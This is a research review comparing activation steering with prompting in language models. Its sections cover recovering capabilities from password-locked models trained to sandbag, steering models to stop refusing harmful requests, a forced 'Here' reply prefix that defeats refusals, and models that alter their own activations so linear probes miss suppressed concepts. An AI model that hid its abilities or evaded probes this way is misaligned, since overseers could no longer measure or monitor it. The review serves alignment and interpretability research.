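*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had already suggested a similar idea about language models, that steering could bring out a wider range of abilities than prompting. In its example, if no training text was both eloquent and mathematical, there might be no prompt that produces eloquent mathematical prose. As with the small blue circle, the model would have seen both properties but never the combination.

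Later work on reasoning gives mixed support. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) built vectors for different kinds of reasoning in base models and used them to steer those models. This fits the view suggested by the title, that later training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step, doesn't fit this view. A vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model had a direction related to backtracking, but it apparently lacked whatever turns that direction into behavior.

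Both studies compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether prompting or steering began to work first during pretraining. The closest evidence from language-model pretraining is that OLMo-3 persona vectors could steer strongly even at low pass rates. She and colleagues found no such early control for anger. Steering could make their model express anger only well after the model could represent it.

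### Bringing out abilities that a model hides

When a model fails at a task, it is usually hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or just didn't use it. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability they know a model has. A password-locked model, for example, is fine-tuned to answer badly unless its prompt contains a password. This imitates sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers can then check whether the ability can be recovered without the password.

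*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) revisited *The Elicitation Game*, a benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). In that benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but adding steering vectors could not. For code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

Le and colleagues replaced addition with a method called reference-grafting:

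h′ = h − (h·v)·v + t·v

Here v is a unit vector along the direction that separates the model's honest activations from its sandbagging ones. The dot product h·v is the model's current position along that direction, and t is its average position when it answers honestly. The formula replaces the current position with t, so every prompt ends up at the same position, whereas adding a vector would move every prompt by the same amount.

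In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the team moved the position about 61% of the way to the honest value, to about 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to 0 was therefore not enough. Le and colleagues suggest that this threshold is why additive steering failed in the earlier benchmark. That explanation seems incomplete, because adding 96·v would also move a typical locked prompt from −28 to 68. The earlier vectors may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layers.

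On multiple-choice questions, grafting at five selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy that 11 password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, lost without the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and random directions recovered nothing. On models released with the original benchmark, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Grafting also recovered at least 92% of the lost coding performance in three models that specialize in code. A general-purpose model recovered just 39% and got worse at coding even with the password.

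These results show that an internal change can succeed without the password in the prompt, but the researchers still used the password to record the honest activations. Someone without a working prompt could not have built the same direction from that model.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) removed this requirement in *Activation Flow*. Their method needs only the locked model and some practice questions with known answers. For each question, they set a target in which the correct letter scores 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong one. They then look for one vector that, when added at a single layer, moves the model toward these targets on all the questions at once. The search takes 40 small steps, recalculating at each one how changes in the activations affect the answer scores. The best version follows only the five directions with the strongest effect on those scores, because matching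 the targets exactly tends to overfit the practice questions.

The direction obtained from 40 labeled questions raised average accuracy on new science questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the same models reached 92% when they answered honestly. On a second dataset that the method had never used, the steered models scored 68%, compared with 73% after fine-tuning. Forty answers can't teach a model much science, so most of the improvement must come from knowledge it already had.

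The locked models were an unusually easy case, though. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that scores 5% can almost certainly tell which answer is right and is avoiding it. A model hides an ability better when it imitates the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team secretly trained some versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Models that imitated a weaker model were harder to catch than models trained from instructions to underperform. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but examples from a different test didn't work. Some models that had not been trained to underperform also improved after the same training,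 so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Internal changes therefore often succeed where the prompts an outsider would try fail. But a working prompt existed for every one of these models, because the researchers needed one to confirm that the ability was there. The results show only that a good prompt can be harder to find than a good internal change.

With one type of lock, the opposite happened, and prompting worked where every internal change the team tried failed. Le and colleagues trained a password-locked model with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Without it, grafting made the answers slightly worse (recovering −11% of the lost accuracy), and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

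### Steered activations that match no prompt

If steering produces a behavior that no known prompt does, there is almost surely no undiscovered prompt that would put the model in the same internal state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. "Non-surjective" means that some activations have no prompt that produces them.

Prompts are made of tokens, so they can all be listed, even if the list never ends. At a given layer and token position, each prompt gives one point in activation space. These points take up no volume in a continuous space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Shifting one of them by a random vector therefore has zero probability of landing exactly on another, just as adding a random real number to a whole number has zero probability of giving another whole number.

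Real steering vectors aren't random, however. A difference in means comes from the same weights as the activations it shifts, so the proof has to rule out a systematic coincidence. For two different prompts, Mishra and colleagues define

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ is the model's weights, r′ is the normal activation for one prompt, r is the activation for the other before the latest addition of the vector, and v is the steering vector. The function g is zero only if the steered and normal activations match exactly. It is also real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The authors therefore needed just one choice of weights for which g is above zero, and they constructed one by hand. It follows that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of giving a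 match, and this remains true across the whole list of prompts.

They also proved that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, and its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps. The authors rely on an earlier result that such training doesn't make the activations of different prompts collide.
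- Each side of the contrast set used to build the vector has at least two prompts. Prompt lengths vary, and no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side.
- The model computes with exact real numbers.

The paper considers the conditions on the contrast set realistic. Read literally, the token condition fails for many chat models because they start every prompt with the same special marker, although a different construction might cover that case. Real computers also round numbers, which makes exact matches possible in principle. The proof doesn't cover models with heavily rounded (quantized) weights, but a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar experimental results.

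Mishra and colleagues steered small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families either to stop refusing harmful requests or to act evil, with 10 prompts for each. They then tried to work backward from the activations to a prompt, testing every token in the vocabulary at one position before moving to the next. This recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead chose the closest token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

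That search only considers prompts of the original length, so the team also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did when steered. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, so the prompts and the vector produced similar behavior through different internal states.

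This also limits what the theorem shows about behavior. Its proof relies on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations, but differently worded questions often get the same answer. A prompt could likewise reproduce a steered behavior without matching the steered activations, or come close enough to them that the difference doesn't affect the behavior. The paper leaves open how close a prompt can come.

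According to the theorem, fixed-vector steering and prompting almost surely reach different internal states, so a working vector doesn't guarantee that a working prompt exists. A working prompt doesn't guarantee a working vector either, although copying all the activations it produces would reproduce its effect.

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with an attack that forces a model's reply to begin with "Here". On an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attack raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. A version trained to resist harmful changes to its activations refused every request under the "Here" attack, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. The team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so these numbers may overstate how much harmful help the models gave.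 A different prompt might also defeat the resistant model. Still, the two methods worked almost equally well on the ordinary model and gave opposite results on the resistant one, so testing only one method would have been misleading.

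## Do larger size and later training make behaviors easier or harder to steer?

The gap between prompting and steering does not clearly shrink as models get larger or train for longer, so it may not be only a sign of an immature model. In one series of small models, more concepts seemed to become steerable with size, but in two other families, steering worked less well on the larger models. The evidence on later training comes mostly from one model family and is too noisy to support firm conclusions.

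### Model size

Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared five base models from the Pythia series. The correct next token for each prompt was one word from one of 23 pairs, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". Billa steered the models with a difference-in-means vector and measured how much more likely the target word became.

| Parameters | Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | Average rise in the target word's probability (percentage points) | Correlation between predicted and measured steering |
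|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 6 | 3.8 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 7 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 | 3.7 | 0.86 |

The number of concepts Billa predicted to be steerable rose from 5 to 9 and then leveled off. Billa counted a concept if the model's output matrix, applied at the best layer, picked the right word for more than 10% of prompts. In actual steering tests, steering worked slightly better on the 410-million-parameter model than on the largest one, and the only big improvement was between the two smallest models.

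The count of steerable concepts may also reflect growing ability more than growing control. In Gemma 2 2B, applying the output matrix at an intermediate layer rarely produced the right word when the model's final answer was wrong. A model that answers more questions correctly will therefore tend to have more concepts counted as steerable. The Pythia scaling results don't include prompted accuracy, so they don't show whether the gap between prompting and steering shrank.

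Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering got weaker with size. They built refusal vectors for Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, added them at one layer at a time, and recorded the largest effect on multiple-choice answers. They summarized the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

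Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so almost all of the decline came between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The curve isn't reliable for other sizes, because the team fitted three adjustable numbers to only three models.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. They didn't check whether a stronger vector would restore the effect, but they list this as a next step.

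In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They used four methods of building the steering vector and ten steering strengths, and their score combined steering success, coherence and variety of wording. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behavior and method, the larger one did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. However, the team added a vector at every layer, and the larger model has more layers, so the same coefficient may have given it a bigger total push.

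The choice of behavior may matter more than size. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* cites earlier analyses in which the dataset used to build a vector explained steerability better than the model did. Billa's test required a specific word and Ali and colleagues' test required a refusal, so there is no strong reason to expect the same trend in both.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites a report that newer or larger models can be more steerable under certain interventions. But the paper counts fine-tuning and adversarial prompting as steering, so greater steerability could mean only that prompts work better.

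### Later training

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from both during and after pretraining. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used them to compare two branches of the 7-billion-parameter model. One branch trains a chat assistant to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the other trains a reasoning model on problems in math, code and science. Both branches go through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons between responses, and finally reinforcement learning.

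Clark's method changes weights instead of adding a vector. It trains a small adapter so that a setting of +1 shifts the activations one way and −1 the other. Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts that told the model it was honest or dishonest, and tested it on yes-or-no questions about 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, in which honesty often conflicts with values such as loyalty.

The score, called Steering F1, counts how often steering flips an answer:

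- N = flips in the intended direction − flips in the wrong direction, or 0 if this is negative
- Precision = N / (N + flips on unrelated questions, such as a favorite color)
- Recall = N / number of honesty questions
- F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 honesty questions, and steering flips 14 answers the right way and 4 the wrong way. N is 10. With 10 flips on unrelated questions, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.1 and F1 is about 17. (Clark also weights flips by how confident the model was originally, and penalizes weak shifts in probability.)

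| Stage | Chat branch, steered | Chat branch, prompted | Reasoning branch, steered | Reasoning branch, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Final model | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Clark hypothesizes that safety training installs filters near the output that block changes of persona, while reasoning training preserves a more flexible internal structure. The evidence for this is weak. Scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 across random seeds, and the steering scores of any two stages in the table differ by at most 6.1. The spread is probably smaller when scores are near zero. In Clark's tests on Gemma-3-1B, for example, two versions of the method averaged 1.8 and 5.2, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.8. A drop from 1.8 to 0.3 could still easily be chance.

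Results from a single model family also can't establish which part of the training was responsible, because the two branches differ in subject matter, response format and reinforcement learning as well as safety data. The only change they share is a lower steering score after DPO, but this would need to appear in other families before anyone could treat it as a general effect of preference training.

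After supervised fine-tuning, telling the chat model to pretend to be honest or dishonest worked better than steering it, but two training stages later neither worked. If that drop is real, later training made this behavior harder to control through either prompting or steering.

The base model scored 0.0 both ways, yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer OLMo-3-7B toward several traits early in pretraining. The zero probably reflects a base model's trouble following instructions, as Clark also suggests, and is weak evidence about whether the model can be steered in general.

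### Recovering from steering partway through an answer

A model can also start to follow a steering vector and then overcome it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to explain various things while steering them toward an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, often tied to recognizable topics. The team set each feature's steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

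In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probabilities and was steered toward body positions throughout its answer. It first framed the answer around standing, sitting and lying, and this attempt scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75, despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each improved in this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. When the 70-billion-parameter model was steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles, it improved in a similar share of responses (3.6%), so the effect isn't limited to autoencoder features.

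Only one of the five models showed much resistance to steering, and it differed from the others in training as well as size, so these results don't establish that resistance grows with size. The researchers also steered it earlier, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48% to 62% for the others, partly because recovery was clearer there. Steering earlier leaves the model more layers to correct the disturbance. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so smaller models may have recovered in ways they missed.

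McKenzie and colleagues looked for the internal features involved by comparing responses paired with the right question to responses paired with the wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. These features contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them. About half of them were equally or less active on off-topic text, so the set doesn't simply detect when a response is off-topic.

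The model can start again just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the vector. When the team copied that text into an unsteered run, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, but only about half of the steered ones did, so the vector made the mistake harder to correct.

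The model's behavior after the restart is more puzzling. The team had the steered model continue from different starting texts and scored the relevance of each continuation. The continuations scored 8.7 with no starting text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of the correction might provide better context, or the restart might engage some internal process that counteracts the vector.

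Prompting can strengthen this resistance. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

### Is the usable range narrowing?

A forum post titled *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* uses this kind of resistance to argue that simple steering may soon fail. A model recovers from a steering vector that is too weak and becomes incoherent under one that is too strong. As models get better at understanding the text they have produced, the minimum strength that works should rise. Unless the maximum strength the model can tolerate rises too, the usable range will shrink and eventually disappear.

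An experiment on Gemma 3 models tested the effect of size by trying to make them call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. Five easy coding questions checked general ability. Smaller models could be steered into giving the wrong answer while still coding reasonably well, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more questions, about geography and planets, showed the same pattern among the three smallest models.

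Steering a model toward false facts may be unusually hard. In the discussion below the post, the author suggests that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a fact difficult to override with one vector. That wouldn't necessarily make their tone or tendency to refuse harder to steer.

Commenters also objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering, and one recommended steering more layers. According to Deshpande and colleagues, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which included experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, showed that steering at every layer expresses concepts better than steering at one. But they found little difference when they checked this on one behavior. The post's author replied to the commenters that even if better methods keep working, control would depend on continually finding them.

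One commenter who works on AntiPaSTO reported no clear limit on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Clark's scores for the four sizes are 38.7, 31.2, 5.5 and 43.9. The first three scores fall with size. The 12-billion score is the best result from a search over settings, and most runs on models that large failed. So a trained change to the weights can still control a larger model, but finding one that works takes more effort. Simple vectors scored 0.0 at all four sizes in the same test.

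To show that the range narrows, a study has to measure both ends of it. Suppose a small model responds at a coefficient of 5 and becomes incoherent at 20, while a large one responds at 50 and becomes incoherent at 200. The range has moved, but it is just as wide in relative terms. The weaker effects that Ali and colleagues found in larger Llama 2 models could reflect such a shift. Deshpande and colleagues have better evidence for narrowing because their score included coherence, but they compared only two models.

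Recovery is still too rare to close the range by itself. Even in Llama-3.3-70B, about 96% of steered responses contained no successful restart. Recovery was most common slightly below McKenzie and colleagues' calibrated strength, and became less common with stronger steering. The argument therefore fits simple attempts to make Gemma 3 state false facts, but there isn't enough evidence to extend it to steering in general.

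### When models change their own activations

"Controllability" can also refer to a model's ability to change its own activations when told to. This is a kind of prompted capability, because the change comes from a prompt and not from an added vector.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread, and measured how far the activations moved along a direction for that concept. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines six skills, including raising a concept's activation, suppressing it, varying its intensity and confining it to part of the sentence.

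Scores for 25 models with 4 to 744 billion parameters ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not consistently rise or fall with parameter count. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and newer models in most families scored lower than older ones. No model could confine a concept to a layer named in the prompt.

Training did raise scores in two OLMo models, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 at the end of pretraining and about 0.4 after chat training. The OLMo-3-7B chat model reached 0.42 but had the lowest steering score of any post-trained stage in Clark's test, so a model that can adjust its own activations on request isn't necessarily easy for researchers to steer.

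This skill could also affect probes. Kowalski and colleagues set linear probes to a 1% false-alarm rate and tested them on nine models. In most of the models, the probes caught nearly every case where the model was told to think about a concept, but only 5% to 21% of cases where it was told not to. Some of those misses may be correct readings, because suppression usually just returned the concept to its level without any instruction.

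## Which behaviors of finished models respond to prompts but not to steering?

Whether steering works as well as prompting seems to depend more on the kind of behavior than on the size of the model. Simple steering vectors often do about as well as prompts at broad goals, such as making a model sound enthusiastic, but much worse at exact ones, such as making it use a particular word. Better training methods have narrowed the gap, and in a few tests steering now works better than prompting.

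### Mentioning a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model has to mention the bridge while still answering the question. The tests covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

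For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the question. For steering, they built a vector from 144 example answers, half of which contained the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths on ten questions per concept, using five questions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it.

A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

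score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero, as when an answer praises the bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that changes activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds small changes to weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
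| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored almost four times as high as difference in means. The difference-in-means directions detected the concepts very well, with an average AUC of 0.942, so they didn't fail for lack of information about the concepts.

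Prompting also improved by half on the larger model, while the steering vectors did not improve. Part of the gap therefore reflects how well the larger model follows instructions, which its developers trained it to do. In one respect, though, the comparison favored steering, because each vector was tried at 14 strengths while each concept got only one prompt.

### What better vectors recovered

Some of the sparse autoencoder features did badly because they were mislabeled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled features by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On topics from several forums, the relabeled features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone,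 so the remaining shortfall must have come mostly from relevance and fluency, which fits the paper's description of steering as "controlled damage".

Training the vector directly helped more. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector so that adding it makes an answer with the concept more likely than the model's ordinary answer, while removing its direction from the activations has the opposite effect. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a RePS vector scored 0.892, closing about three quarters of the gap between difference in means (0.322) and prompting (1.075). At layer 31 it scored only 0.624. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, RePS scored 1.269 and prompting 1.547.

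Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, closed the rest of the gap by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. Their method lets the strength depend on the activation itself:

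h′ = h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The method trains v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. When w·h + b is negative, λ is zero and the method doesn't steer that token. Applied at every layer, the method scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075. On the 2B model, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant.

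So prompting beat steering on AxBench largely because the steering vectors were weak. Prompting may still work better for topics, though. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that prompting remained the strongest method on AxBench, but that its steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it covered.

These trained methods need many examples of the behavior. Wu, Yu and colleagues used answers written by a stronger model. Heyman and Vandeputte did the same on AxBench, but for personality traits they used the model's own successful responses to prompts. Their results show that a good vector exists for many behaviors that can be prompted, but the methods would be of little use for a behavior that nobody could demonstrate.

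### From broad goals to exact words

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval to test how precise a goal can be before steering fails. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts at each of three levels:

- Level 1 sets a broad goal, such as expressing enthusiasm.
- Level 2 adds a way of doing it, such as using celebratory emphasis.
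- Level 3 requires an exact piece of text, such as the word "hooray".

For personality, one sequence goes from expressing autonomy to describing decisions as self-made to using the word "self-authored". For language features, another goes from redundancy to immediate paraphrase to the characters "(i.e.,". Scoring works as in AxBench, but each part runs from 0 to 4. These are the overall scores for Gemma 2 9B:

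| Goal | No steering | Prompt | Difference in means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, level 1 | 0.58 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Personality, level 2 | 1.01 | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Personality, level 3 | 0.06 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |
| Sentiment, level 1 | 1.61 | 3.18 | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| Sentiment, level 2 | 1.40 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| Sentiment, level 3 | 0.00 | 2.99 | 0.08 | 1.64 |
| Language features, level 1 | 1.38 | 2.72 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
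| Language features, level 2 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 2.78 | 2.16 |
| Language features, level 3 | 0.15 | 3.21 | 0.14 | 2.00 |

At level 1, difference-in-means and RePS vectors both did about as well as the prompt. At level 3, difference in means did no better than no steering, and RePS closed only part of the gap between no steering and prompting. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Averaged over the three domains at level 3, prompting scored 3.11 on Qwen and 2.72 on Llama, RePS scored about 1.0 on each, and difference in means scored 0.14 and 0.16.

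Xu and colleagues describe steering as far behind prompting at level 2 as well, but the gap in their results is much smaller there. The better steering method averaged 2.85 on Gemma, 2.74 on Qwen and 2.83 on Llama, compared with 3.21, 2.84 and 3.12 for prompting. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap on Qwen and Llama by raising the prompting averages to 3.36 and 3.50. Even so, steering collapsed only when the goal was an exact word.

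A likely reason is that "hooray" has to appear once, in a sensible place. A prompt can name the word and let the model choose where to put it. A constant vector pushes toward the word at every token, so a weak push may never produce it and a strong one may produce it repeatedly. The training data could also contribute, because the answers in each pair differ as little as possible. At level 3 the only meaningful difference may be a single word, and its effect could get lost if the vector averages over the whole answer. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best settings for every concept, particularly at levels 2 and 3.

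Format rules provide some evidence for the first explanation. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of rule that a script can check, such as dividing a response into sections. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
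| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Best steering result at any number of layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Letting the steering strength vary made a nearly useless vector work most of the time. It may do the same for exact words, but Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test their method on SteerEval.

Five of the 12 types of rule need an extra detail, such as the number of sections. A single vector for "use several sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three. When the team left out those five types, their all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models. For several types of rule, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along one direction.

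### Traits, roles and real people

The public-figures result from the start of this report comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. The study measured both prompting and steering on the same 50 behaviors, sorted into five groups, in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt was a short description of the role ("You are...") followed by a question. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

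| Group | Examples | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior | Deception, sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Familiar roles | Pirate, vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 89.1 | 51.4 |

The fifth group, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters.

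Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The model has that knowledge, since it plays Marie Curie well when prompted. But a single vector seems unable to call up many separate facts and habits of speech at the right moments. This limit resembles the trouble with exact words, and it would explain why steering works well on personality traits in both studies.

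The ranking of the groups is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers tested different steering strengths, familiar roles and style peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower. This nearly reverses the table's order, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. The researchers also steered only at layer 15, so some behaviors might have responded better to steering at other layers.

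The scores in the table also measure only how strongly the behavior appears. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison by adjusting the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. They tested three harmful traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), also on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting scored 95.7, a difference-in-means vector scored 30.2, and their own trained method scored 96.4. The near-tie that Bas and Novak found for misaligned behavior therefore probably depended on accepting much less coherent text.

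### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also hide that a vector helps on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect on the same behavior varied widely between inputs, and that some behaviors couldn't be steered at all.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed up with the same 36 sets of two-choice questions and the Llama 2 7B chat model. For each question, they measured how much the model favored the answer that showed the behavior:

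m = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

The effect of steering is m with the vector minus m without it. Suppose the behavior is honesty and the question is whether the sky is often blue. Without steering, the model gives "Yes" a score of 4 and "No" a score of 1, so m is 3. With steering, the scores are 4.5 and 2.5, so m is 2. The effect is −1, which counts as moving the wrong way, even though the model still answers "Yes".

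Steering pushed the answers to about a third of all test questions in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. At 50%, a vector is as likely to push an answer in the wrong direction as in the right one. A user who sees only the positive average could miss this.

Braun and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the training examples was the cause. They varied whether the example already included the answer, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and whether five worked examples came first. This leaves seven usable combinations out of eight, because in one the positive and negative examples don't differ.

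All seven prompt types produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behavior often differed greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet behaviors that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behavior, or on how the questions test it, than on the wording of the examples.

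A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either. For most behaviors in Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors built from 150 pairs of activations already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors built from 500. The main experiments used 250 pairs, so more data of the same kind would have produced almost the same vector.

This evidence comes from one older model, one layer and single-token answers. Braun and colleagues always tested steering on plain questions, so their results don't show how often an instruction in the prompt would have moved the same answers the wrong way. Prompting may be more reliable, but a direct comparison would need to measure both methods on each question.

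### Where steering beats prompting

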